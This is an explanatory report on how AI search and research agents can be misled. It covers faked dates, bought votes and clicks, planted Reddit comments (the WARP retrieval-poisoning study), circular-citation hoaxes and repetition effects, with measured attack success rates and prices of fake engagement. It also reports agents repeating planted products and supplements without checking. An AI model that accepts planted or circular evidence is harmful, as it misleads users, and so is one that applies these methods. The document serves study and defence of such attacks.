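Site owners can make minor edits to reset a page's date and move it up the search results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a newer date also raises a passage's rank when a language model ranks the results. They took 129 queries from two collections of passages built for TREC, a long-running series of tests of search systems. For each query, a keyword search picked 100 passages and a model ranked them. The researchers then added an invented publication date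 to each passage, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The dates rose by one year per passage, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last. The model then ranked the passages again.

To measure the effect, they compared the dates at the top of the list before and after the second ranking:

year shift for the top K = average year of the top K after the second ranking − average year of the top K before it

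Suppose a list has three passages, A, B and C, dated 2023, 2024 and 2025. If the second ranking moves C to the top, the order becomes C, A, B.

- For the top one, the shift is 2025 − 2023 = 2 years.
- For the top two, the average goes from 2023.5 to 2024, a shift of half a year.
- For all three, the shift is zero, because reordering a list doesn't change its average.

All seven models moved the average year of the top ten forward, by between 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B on the 2021 collection) and 4.8 years (LLaMA3-8B on the 2022 collection). Reversing the list would have produced a shift of 90 years, so relevance still mattered far more than the date. However, a few passages moved a long way. Replacing one passage in the top ten with another from 48 places below it would produce a shift of 4.8 years. Every model moved at least one passage by 61 places or more, and the largest single move was 95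 places.

Fang and colleagues also gave four open models pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one, they dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked again. LLaMA3-8B reversed 25.2% of its choices on average, LLaMA3-70B 21.0%, Qwen2.5-7B 12.1% and Qwen2.5-72B 8.9%. Because the passages in each pair were equally relevant, these figures don't measure how often a recent date would lead a model to choose a poor page over a good one.

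The design probably exaggerates the preference for new dates. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved up into it made it look newer, whatever the reason for the move. Models aren't perfectly consistent, so a second ranking might have moved some passages even if every date had been the same, and the study didn't test for this. A random shuffle would also produce the pattern the study found, in which the top of the list became newer and the bottom older, with little change in the middle. The pairwise test has a similar problem because the new date always went to the passage the model had rejected. *The Silent Judge* avoids this problem by swapping the labels, and its results make it more likely that at least part of the effect is a real preference.

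The models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones generally moved passages less than smaller ones from the same company. Few real search results claim to be from 1926. Ranking also differs from answering, because a model may still read a page that has dropped three places, or reject one at the top. Oh and colleagues found small effects in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which suggests that newer models might do better at ranking too, but they tested only answers.

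### The age of the pages that AI systems cite

In *Navigating the Shift*, a 2026 workshop paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues at the University of Toronto studied which pages real search products cite. They asked three AI systems and Google for rankings of consumer electronics and cars, with 100 queries for each subject. They collected up to ten links per query and looked for a date in each page's metadata and visible text.

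| System | Electronics: median age | Electronics: pages with a date | Cars: median age | Cars: pages with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 93% | 148 days | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93% | 162 days | 73% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 63% | 217 days | 43% |
| Google | 130 days | 62% | 493 days | 44% |

The AI systems cited newer pages than Google for both subjects, and the gap was much wider for cars. But this comparison includes only pages with a date, and more than half of Google's links about cars had no date. The dates came from the publishers, so an old page with a new date would count as new.

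The gap doesn't prove that the models selected pages by date. On a separate set of electronics questions, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that social platforms made up 34% of Google's sources, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. Claude and GPT-4o relied more on independent media and review sites, which often publish a new list of the best phones every year. An AI system that preferred such sites would cite newer pages even if it ignored dates.

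A more widely quoted figure comes from Ahrefs, a marketing firm with a commercial interest in getting site owners to work on their visibility in AI answers. According to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, Ahrefs asked ChatGPT for recommendations in late 2025 and found that nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 blog posts ChatGPT cited had been updated that year. BGR concludes that recency was the most important factor in getting a post included. Supporting that conclusion would require the same figure for posts that ChatGPT didn't cite. If 80% of those had also been updated in 2025, the date would have made no difference.

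### New pages have had less time to be checked

A new page is less likely to be out of date than an old one, but readers, moderators and search companies have had less time to find out whether it's false. Which risk matters more depends on how quickly the facts change.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 new pages about weedkillers are fake, and that half of the remaining fakes disappear each month as people report them. Honest pages stay up, but some of them go out of date. The table shows what share of the surviving pages are wrong, either because they're fake or because they've expired. (All the rates are invented.)

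| Question | Honest pages that expire each month | Wrong when new | Wrong after two months | Wrong after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do dandelions spread? | 0% | 10% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Which weedkillers are on sale? | 2% | 10% | 7% | 22% |
| What does this weedkiller cost? | 20% | 10% | 38% | 93% |

For the price, the newest page is the best choice even though a tenth of new pages are fake. For the question about dandelions, a year-old page is much safer. For the question about which products are on sale, the best page is about two months old. This assumes that somebody is looking for the fakes. In a data void there may be nobody looking, so an old page may be no safer than a new one.

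### Publishers' dates and first-seen dates

A system can use this reasoning only if it knows a page's real age. A seller can put today's date on a page if the system favors new pages, or a 2019 date if it favors long-standing ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking rule that gave equal weight to relevance and recency, with a small bonus for text that mentioned replacing earlier advice. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. When the dates were wrong, the rule never picked the current document and did worse than ranking by relevance alone.

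A date recorded independently by a crawler or web archive is much harder to fake than one printed on the page. If a page is dated 2019 but a crawler first found it last week, the printed date is suspicious. It may still be correct, because sites move pages to new addresses and crawlers can be slow to find obscure ones. A first-seen date therefore shows only that the page is at least that old.

The opposite mismatch is harder to interpret. A page dated today that a crawler first recorded in 2019 might have been carefully updated, or it might be the same text with a new date. If the crawler or an archive kept a copy from 2019, software can compare the two versions and show how much has changed.

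First-seen dates can also mislead, because they usually belong to a page's address rather than its words. Someone who buys an expired gardening blog gets its old first-seen dates and its links, and can then replace the text. To prevent this, the record would have to show when each claim first appeared. Wikipedia comes close, because its software saves and dates every revision.

If a system ignored product pages until they were three months old, a seller could still publish a page and wait. But the seller would earn nothing from the page during those months, and a search company might remove it before they were over.

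### Which questions should reward freshness

Freshness should count for more when the true answer changes quickly, as with prices, breaking news, software versions and current medical advice. Martinez cites a 2026 experiment in which recent dates made AI systems more likely to use a page, but warns that a recent date doesn't necessarily help with a stable definition.

A preference for new pages can make answers to questions about the past less accurate. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on what the law said at particular times. With web search, answers about the period since late October 2014 scored about 0.20 to 0.24 points higher than answers about earlier years. Models that relied on their training or on a curated collection of laws showed no significant difference, which suggests that web search was returning the wrong version of older laws.

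Even when a question calls for current information, a page's date may not be enough. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document twice, asking once about a day when its advice still applied and once about a day when it no longer did. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer correctly in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt included the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. An official body that withdraws its advice could therefore help AI systems by putting the end date on the old page.

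Product recommendations are the hardest case because they go out of date and sellers have a reason to lie. A search system could favour pages that a crawler first saw some months ago and whose text has changed since. This would hinder a dishonest seller who registered a domain last week, but it would also hide an honest new shop for its first few months.

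## What votes, clicks and popularity show about a page

An honest new shop also starts without the votes, clicks and reviews that established pages have collected. Popularity can affect an AI answer in two ways. It can move a page or comment to a place where the system is more likely to retrieve it, though the model may not be given any information about that popularity. The model can also treat a vote count, star rating or sales claim as evidence. The first effect is easier to document because Google staff have testified in court about how the company's search ranking works.

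### How clicks affect a search ranking

In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on what Google must do after losing an antitrust case. According to the ruling, Google records which results people click, how long they hover over a link, and how quickly they come back from a page. Its Navboost system adds up the clicks for each query and page. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of data from users worldwide, as much as Bing receives in more than 17 years.

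Google's AI features share these ranking systems, so clicks affect which pages the model receives. Clicks seem to have less effect on the model itself. According to the court, Google doesn't use click data in the first stage of training its Gemini models because it judged that doing so wouldn't be worthwhile. It does use some "Search data" to train the model that writes its AI summaries, but the plaintiffs never established what kind of data or how much.

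A click shows that a result looked promising, and a reader who stays on the page has probably found something that seemed useful. Both are good evidence of a page's quality when people can spot a mistake at once. Someone looking for a bank's login page, for example, will leave quickly if the link leads elsewhere. Both are much weaker evidence when a mistake takes longer to notice. A gardener may read a misleading review of a weedkiller to the end, buy the product, and discover six weeks later that it didn't work. By then the visit has already counted in the page's favour.

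Common queries get so many real clicks that it is hard to distort their results with fake ones, but rare queries get fewer. In an example from the testimony, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*, a page has three clicks for a query. A few fake clicks would outnumber those, though Google may well give such small counts little weight. For rare queries, Google also uses RankEmbed, a model trained on search logs and human raters' scores, to judge how well a page's meaning fits the query.

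### How early votes attract more votes

On a site such as Reddit, votes help decide which comments people see first. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied whether Reddit Answers, the site's AI search feature, favours the same comments. They prepared 10,000 questions from real posts in 20 advice communities, submitted each three times, and collected 14.68 million comments from the threads that the system retrieved. Within a thread, Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and that replied directly to the original post. Those comments may also have been better, and an observational study can't fully separate the effects of prominence and quality.

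Prominence would be a better guide to quality if people voted independently. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether they do by giving randomly chosen comments on a social news site one early upvote. These comments were no better than the rest on average, but the upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the comments' final ratings by 25% on average. An early downvote didn't have the opposite effect, because other users corrected it.

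A comment's final score depends partly on which votes came first, which Taylor (2013) calls path dependence in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the experiment. A seller who wants a comment near the top may therefore need to supply only the first few votes. Later votes come from real people, so deleting the fake ones afterward won't fully undo their effect. The experiment is old and took place on a single site, so the percentages may not apply to Reddit today.

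People also upvote comments for reasons other than accuracy. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old joke from Reddit. Any upvotes on a joke like this show that people found it funny. A person reading the thread would probably have understood that the comment was a joke, but the AI summary presented it as cooking advice.

### What fake popularity costs

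Most large platforms require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and dealers sell access to numbers that can receive one. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. At the average American price, a buyer who used the worse supplier and had to pay for failed codes would spend about $1.24 per working account.

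For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement on seven platforms in late 2025. In the part of the test that used advertisements, they bought 17,442 comments for €121, or about 0.7 cents each. At ten times that price, 300 comments would cost €21, far less than the $240 a month that the weedkiller seller in the earlier example stood to gain.

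The platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts within five weeks, up from 13% in 2024. But removing an account doesn't necessarily remove the fake engagement it produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the accounts, yet 70% of the fake engagement remained after four weeks. The share remaining was 43% on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook and 100% on Bluesky.

In Spence's terms, a vote or comment count does little to separate honest senders from dishonest ones. A gardener may need years of good advice to earn a following that a seller can imitate for a few dollars. The NATO test didn't include Reddit, though, and the published Cambridge figures include no Reddit prices. Convincing accounts with a long posting history probably cost more than new ones. None of these prices covers fake clicks on Google's results.

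### When a model reads a claim of popularity

The second route requires the model to see some sign of popularity. The search results described earlier contain an address, a title, a date and some text, so a vote count reaches the model only if it appears in the text. A seller can write a claim of popularity into that text.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such a claim is worth. They showed models two product cards with the same price, star rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one. Some sentences claimed popularity, from a vague remark to a figure of over 100,000 customers. Others claimed that experts recommended the product or that few were left in stock. The researchers then raised the price of the product with the added sentence until the model chose it only half the time. If a $100 pair of headphones reached that point at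 $110, the claim was worth 10% of the price.

This method reveals differences that counting choices would miss. When the prices were equal, six of the sentences looked about equally powerful, because each won at least 95% of the time, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. A sentence worth 21.4% makes a model as likely to recommend a $121.40 pair of headphones as an equivalent pair at $100. Jev, a model that outputs a probability instead of text, resisted most of the sentences but responded to the strongest claims of popularity.

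Following a claim of popularity can be reasonable, since a true sales figure gives a buyer some useful information. But the models had no evidence for the figure beyond the seller's claim. They also had to choose one of the two products, and couldn't search for more information as a real shopping agent might. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

Other experiments found similar effects. Shopping agents in an MIT Media Lab study responded to changes in ratings, and the models Schuster and colleagues tested tended to favour social media accounts with more followers. But none of these three studies changed only the number of votes on a comment in a forum page returned by a search and measured the effect on the answer. That would test more directly whether upvotes make a search agent more likely to accept a comment's claims.

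### A new comment on a popular page

A seller may not need to fake votes, and can instead add a comment to a thread that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech, measures how far a short addition to such a page can spread. The researchers call the attack WARP, for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning.

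The researchers first looked for pages worth attacking. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling an internet service, choosing antivirus software and finding Mexican food near Austin. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit.

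The same pages often turned up for different questions. For each page, the researchers calculated:

recurrence = number of questions on the topic for which the system retrieved the page ÷ total number of questions on the topic

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that appeared for two or more questions. But the questions on each topic were mostly rewordings of one to three original questions, so some repetition was to be expected.

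To test an attack without changing the live web, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results on their way to each system. They chose the user-generated page that the system had retrieved most often for the topic. Whenever a search returned that page, they added about 13 words to its snippet, promoting an invented product or service. If no search returned the page, the system saw nothing unusual. As before, the chance of success is the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance of adoption, which here means that the report names the product. For Co-STORM, this is:

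0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307, or 30.7%

| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the product, once returned | Report named the product, all runs | Report cited the altered page, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 60.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 55.2% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

Co-STORM cited the altered page every time a search returned it, but named the invented product in only about half of those reports. Among reports where a search had returned the page, 38–51% named the product. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this range as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Across all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the page and 22–37% named the product.

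When the researchers altered three pages per topic instead of one, the share of all reports that named the product rose to between 33% and 46%, mostly because a search was more likely to return at least one of the altered pages.

A snippet is so short that 13 extra words make up a large part of it, so the team also tested whole Reddit threads. They added a longer passage to the end of the thread, where it made up no more than 4% of the text that the systems retrieved. Once a search had returned an altered page, 30% to 53% of reports named the product, and the rate across all runs was 18% to 31%. (The abstract calls the first range a citation rate as well, and attributes it to an attack on a whole subreddit, but it comes from this test of three pages.)

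The effect of an altered page depended heavily on its subject. Once a search had returned a single altered page, snippets from it put an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the company fitted naturally into a discussion of local services, while the model was less likely to accept an unknown currency.

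These results show that a comment can benefit from a page's place in the search results without any votes of its own, but they are a less reliable guide to how often this would work today. The researchers chose their target pages by watching the systems' searches, which an outsider usually can't do. They also put the text directly into the snippet, whereas on the live web Google chooses the snippet and a moderator may delete the comment before Google indexes it. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. In the SearchGEO tests, some newer models resisted planted pages almost completely.

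Other choices made the attack harder. In the whole-thread test, the passage came last, where a system that shortens long pages is most likely to cut it. A real attacker might use fake votes to move the comment up the thread, which would combine the two methods.

### How exposed the commercial systems are

The researchers gave the same 176 questions to two commercial products, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research, and examined their citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). Nineteen of Gemini's citations were to a single YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service. In every topic, Gemini cited at least one user-generated page for two or more questions.

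Gemini therefore gives an attacker more opportunities, at least on these topics. But Zhang and colleagues didn't attack either product from start to finish, because they couldn't intercept searches on the companies' servers and considered it unethical to post false text on the live web. Gemini might have ignored a planted comment on a page it cited. OpenAI's system might have read many Reddit threads without citing them, so its low figure doesn't show that it is safe.

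### The supplement communities

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The community has about 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. The moderators said that companies were using it to influence AI search and that many AI-written posts had added to the problem, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* quotes one moderator as asking, "how do we prevent actual physical harm?"

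Zhang and colleagues present the restriction as a response to publicity about an early version of their paper, but the moderators quoted by 404 Media attributed it to the spam itself. Another 404 Media article, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, reports that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors had noticed their sites filling up with this kind of promotion. The restriction is good evidence that companies were trying to influence AI answers, but it doesn't show how often they succeeded.

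To estimate the possible harm, the Cornell team adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts about supplements with little reliable evidence behind them. They then simulated an attack on Co-STORM that promoted a nonexistent compound. A search returned the altered text for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 of those 99 reports (46.5%) named the compound, or 10% of all reports.

The overall rate was about a third of Co-STORM's rate in the main test, almost entirely because searches returned the altered text less often. When a search did return it, Co-STORM was nearly as likely to repeat it as in the main test. The supplement questions were much more varied than the main test's reworded questions, which suggests that the main test overstated how many users a single altered page would reach.

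The 10% includes every report that named the compound, even those that didn't directly recommend it. One report mentioned that some dissatisfied users of a real drug had switched to the invented one. A reader looking for an alternative might still take that as a suggestion, and the product could be something to swallow or inject.

### What popular community pages offer

The restriction on r/biohackers also stops honest members from starting a discussion about how a treatment affected them. This is a loss because some first-hand experience exists nowhere else. Goyal and colleagues give as examples what a diagnosis feels like from week to week and whether a financial decision worked out for someone in similar circumstances. A gardener with the same heavy soil can add to a weedkiller manufacturer's list of ingredients by describing what the lawn looked like the following spring. An internet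 company has little reason to publish how difficult it is to cancel its service.

A system that dropped all user-generated content would lose these accounts along with the planted ones. A system can also lose the personal experience while keeping the pages. Reddit Answers was more likely to select formal comments that told people what to do, and less likely to select personal accounts. Its rewriting then weakened the personal accounts further, sharply reducing the use of words such as "I" and "my".

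Wording such as "It worked on my lawn after two tries" shows that the advice comes from one person's experience, so the reader can allow for differences in soil and weather. If an AI system turns it into an instruction to apply the product twice, the advice sounds more general than it is. A system that favours formal instructions might also choose a confident recommendation planted by a seller over an honest gardener's hesitant one, although Goyal and colleagues didn't test planted comments.

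Votes are more useful in some communities than in others. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found that Reddit communities with well-established institutions did more of their own moderation, while others consistently upvoted unreliable content. Even a heavily used site can have pages that nobody checks. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undetected for more than a decade.

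## What agreement between sources shows about a claim

A reader who can't tell whether anyone has checked a page can look for a second page that makes the same claim. This helps much less if the second writer copied the first, and not at all if one person invented the claim and wrote both pages.

### How much another source adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how large the difference is. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a 5% chance of being true has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. New evidence multiplies those odds:

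new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose a gardener hears that a new weedkiller kills clover without harming grass, and thinks there is a 5% chance this is true. Suppose also that a reviewer is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One such review triples the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. If three reviewers each test the product on their own lawns and report the same result, the odds triple three times, to 27:19, and the probability is about 59%.

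If the second and third reviewers copied the first, the probability stays at 14%, because they would have repeated the first review whether it was right or wrong. If the manufacturer wrote all three reviews, the probability stays at 5%, because the manufacturer would have praised the product either way.

Readers usually don't know which of these situations they are in, and even a small suspicion of copying matters. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of reporting the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that all three reviews come from a single one. Then the chance that all three agree is:

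- if the claim is true: 0.9 × 0.6^3 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.254
- if the claim is false: 0.9 × 0.2^3 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.027

The first number is about nine times the second, so the probability is 33% instead of 59%. Three reviewers working independently would rarely make the same mistake, so when the same false claim appears in all three reviews, copying is the cause about three-quarters of the time.

### An invented championship

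6 Nimmt! is a card game from 1994 that, as far as Stoner knew, had no world championship. He bought a domain for about $12 and posted a press release, written by a language model, announcing that he had won the title in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph about his victory to the game's Wikipedia article, citing only the press release. This took him about twenty minutes. When he asked several chatbots who the world champion was, they named him.

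The Wikipedia citation made the claim look better supported than it was. Anyone who followed it would find a second page that agreed with the first. Stoner calls this circular citation because he wrote both the claim and its source. The graph below shows where each text came from.

```
            Stoner's invention
                    |
                    v
        Press release on his site
             |             |
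             |             v
             |    Wikipedia paragraph
             |             |
             v             v
             Chatbot's answer
```

Stoner wrote both of the pages behind the chatbot's answer, so they count as one independent source. Under Bayes' rule, that source doesn't change the probability that the championship existed, because Stoner would have written the same pages whether or not it did.

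A hoax like this can also gain sources that its author didn't write. If a journalist took the title from Wikipedia and mentioned it in a newspaper article, a Wikipedia editor could cite that article in place of the press release. The sourcing would then be circular, and a reader would find it much harder to trace the claim back to Stoner.

This was one person's informal test. Stoner deliberately chose an obscure question, and estimated that a search would bring up perhaps ten meaningful sources on the internet. He doesn't report how many times he asked each chatbot. He also never tested the website without the Wikipedia edit, so the chatbots may have been relying on Wikipedia's reputation more than on the agreement between the two pages. The edit had been in place since early 2025 and disappeared within minutes of his blog post about it.

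### Several sources or several copies

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of agreement more carefully in a follow-up to their main SearchGEO experiment. They used Gemini 3 Flash, which had done worst in the main experiment, and varied how many of its ten search results promoted an invented product or service. The model endorsed the product or service in 39% of cases when one source promoted it, 55% when two distinct sources did, and 77% when three did.

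The second page roughly doubled the odds of an endorsement, and the third nearly tripled them. A reader who treated each page as new evidence would respond in much the same way. But all the pages came from a single imagined seller, so the extra ones should have made no difference.

The success rate stayed about the same whether the researchers showed Gemini 3 Flash the same institutional page once, twice or three times, so the model seemed to discount plain copies. The position of the planted pages had no statistically significant effect. The success rate for three agreeing pages was 77.3% at the top of the list, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. With only about 44 cases for each position, however, the test could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

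The distinct pages were also of different types, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, so the experiment can't show whether the number of sources or their variety influenced the model.

Agreement between sources had more effect on some subjects than on others. Across all 13 models in the main test, three agreeing pages succeeded in 42.0% of legal cases and 38.5% of consumer software cases, but only 10.5% of finance cases and 8.4% of health cases. The models may have assigned lower prior odds to claims about unknown supplements and investments. Developers may also have trained them to be more careful on those subjects.

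The models didn't seem to discount sources that openly depended on each other. The citation chain's three pages all led back to one official-looking page, so they should have counted as little more than one source. Yet the chain was at least as effective as three pages that didn't cite each other on all ten non-Gemini models. Kimi K2.6 endorsed the target in 29.5% of cases with the chain and 2.3% with the separate pages. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models recommend something unfamiliar only when an authority backs the agreement. If so, the official-looking page may explain most of the chain's effect.

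### When repetition does persuade a model

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition had a much larger effect. The 13 models they tested normally preferred a government agency's description of a fictional person or product to a social media account's. The researchers presented each description as a table of facts, then strengthened the social media side in three ways. The last column shows the average shift in the models' preference, in percentage points of probability.

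| What the model received against the government's table | Different accounts | Copies of the table | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account's table, shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |
| Two accounts' identical tables, shown separately | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table with both accounts named above it | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |

The models responded to how many times a table appeared and hardly at all to how many accounts shared it. Showing one account's table twice made all 13 models prefer it to the government's, although the second copy contained no new information. When two accounts shared a single table, the models still preferred the government's. Bayes' rule implies almost the opposite weighting, because only a second account could provide independent evidence. People make a similar mistake, called the illusory truth effect, in which hearing a statement again makes it seem more accurate.

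Telling the models to ignore repetition weakened its effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Further training worked better. Combined with a reminder to consider credibility, it cut the effect from 33.2 points to 7.2 in one small Gemma model.

Repetition can overturn a preference for a more credible source, as Schuster and colleagues claim, but they tested this under conditions quite unlike a web search. Their models had only two or three tables to read, and repeating one raised its share of the evidence from a half to two-thirds. In Chen and colleagues' test, three copies filled three of the ten search results, and the other seven were real pages. Schuster and colleagues also made their models choose between two answers, without reasoning, and measured small changes in probability. Gemini 3 Flash could search again and then write a full answer, which counted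 as a success for the attacker only if it endorsed the target, so a modest change in the model's preference might not have shown up.

The studies also used different models. Schuster and colleagues used open-weight models, most of them now a generation or two old, while Chen and colleagues tested repetition on only one model. Chen and colleagues' result is the better guide to how a current search agent behaves, but a result from one model is weak evidence that search agents in general ignore copies.

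Neither study covers the very common case in which several unrelated sites publish the same press release. The nearest equivalent is the table row with two accounts and two identical copies, which had the largest effect of the three. A useful next experiment would put the same text on several sites in a search agent's results and compare its effect with that of separately written pages.

### Support that a page claims for itself

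A seller can also make a claim look corroborated without adding any pages. Bi and colleagues did this in their most elaborate planted pages by including ratings, certificates and user feedback. All three versions used the same number of pages, so only the presentation changed.

An AI judge scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it recognised that this evidence was unverifiable or only seemed independent. The average score across ten agents fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for the most elaborate version. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap". Warning the agents about poisoned pages raised scores at every level of elaboration, but the average still fell by 0.51 from the simplest version to the most elaborate.

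The effect on recommendations was less consistent. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the invented brand in 29.7% of cases after seeing the bare assertions and in 51.6% after seeing the elaborate pages. For Kimi K3 the rates were 37.5% and 35.9%, so the extra support made no real difference.

The researchers also counted how often agents checked a brand properly, by searching for independent evidence about it and then opening a new page that wasn't one of the planted ones. Agents did this in about 2% of cases without the warning. With the warning, they did it in about 17%, whichever version they had seen. But even with the warning, agents wrongly recommended the brand in 28.6% of answers after seeing bare assertions and in 38.6% after seeing the elaborate version.

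According to the paper's abstract, checking rarely led agents to correct themselves. However, its detailed counts suggest that agents more often failed to check than checked and ignored the result. Agents that received the warning visibly began to accept a brand in 331 cases. By a separate count in the same study, they began to accept a brand and then checked it properly in only 23 cases, and they dropped the brand in 17 of those. The 23 cases are too few to show how well checking works.

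An invented brand is also harder to check than a false statement about a real one, because no page contradicts it. The agent has to notice that nobody but the seller mentions the product. If a weedkiller really had certificates and thousands of satisfied users, somebody else would probably have written about it.

### Whether wider searching dilutes planted pages

An agent that reads more pages should be harder to mislead, because a seller's few planted pages make up less of what it reads. Three planted pages are 30% of a list of ten results. If seven more searches each return ten pages, none of them planted, that share falls below 4%.

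Some evidence supports this. Breadcrumbing is an attack in which someone inserts entries into an agent's search results without knowing how the agent works. According to Luo and colleagues' survey, its effect depends on how many planted entries appear in each round of searching, not on the total. An attacker with a fixed number of entries therefore loses influence as the agent keeps searching. This fits an earlier result from Dong and colleagues, in which forcing a model to run nine searches instead of three made it less likely to give the unsafe answer. It also fits Bi and colleagues' finding, in tests on two models, that agents did better when they searched for themselves, even on questions where the model saw planted pages under both set-ups.

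But the Breadcrumbing result also means that dilution fails if the planted text comes back in every round. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested an extreme case, in which an attacker had tampered with the retriever, the component that chooses documents for the agent. For at least 99.8% of questions, one of the three documents retrieved in every round was the attacker's choice. The agents searched for about one round longer than usual, yet their scores for matching the correct answer fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points.

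The promoted document in that experiment was an existing article about Pavia Cathedral, so the agents lost space to an irrelevant page rather than being persuaded by a false one. An ordinary seller can't tamper with Google's retriever, but the same page can still keep returning without tampering. For example, one system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 of its questions about two vacuum cleaners.

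A false claim that appears only once can still mislead an agent that stops searching too early. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed agents in an artificial web and put one false article at the top of their first ten search results. The agents' accuracy fell sharply, although they could have searched again and read accurate articles. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding about position, because the experiment compared a list with the false article at the top to a list without it, and the article might have done as much harm in fifth place.

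Dilution also works better for facts than for recommendations. Honest pages about the boiling point of water all give the same number, so three pages with a false number stand out. Recommendations for weedkillers vary much more. If 20 honest pages recommend 15 brands between them, three planted pages that all recommend an invented brand may give it more support than most of the real ones have. For a question like Stoner's, further searching finds no honest pages about the championship.

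### What a test of independence could examine

A search system needs to estimate how many separate origins its sources have, and counting websites isn't enough. Luo and colleagues labelled retrieved text with its provenance and found that an attacker could get around the labels by spreading the bait over several sites. Voting methods have the same difficulty because they assume most sources are good. The table lists some evidence that a better test could use.

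| What to compare | Sign of a shared origin | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Both pages trace back to one document | A writer can leave out the real source |
| Wording | The same unusual phrases or the same mistakes | Honest pages may quote the same product label, and a language model can reword a copy |
| Dates | Someone registered the cited site shortly before citing it | A real event also produces new sites and a burst of coverage |
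| Ownership | One person or company controls both pages | Owners can hide their names or use separate accounts |
| First-hand evidence | Neither writer tested the product or saw the event | A seller can invent a test |

Stoner's hoax would fail several of these checks. Stoner points out that software could easily detect a recent Wikipedia addition that cites a single outside source on a newly registered domain. He also warns that closely matching phrases suggest copying rather than confirmation.

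Forged pages are harder to detect when the forger removes such signs. Chen and colleagues had edited them out of their planted pages, including reused author names, so a test based on wording and dates would probably have treated those pages as independent. Ownership and first-hand evidence are harder to fake, but also harder for a search system to check.

Deleting every duplicate would be too crude. Schuster and colleagues note that it would have worked in their simple experiment, but that real documents are harder to match and that a system shouldn't ignore who published them. A newspaper article that mostly repeats a press release still adds some evidence if the newspaper phoned a turf laboratory to confirm the release before printing it, but adds none if the newspaper didn't check.

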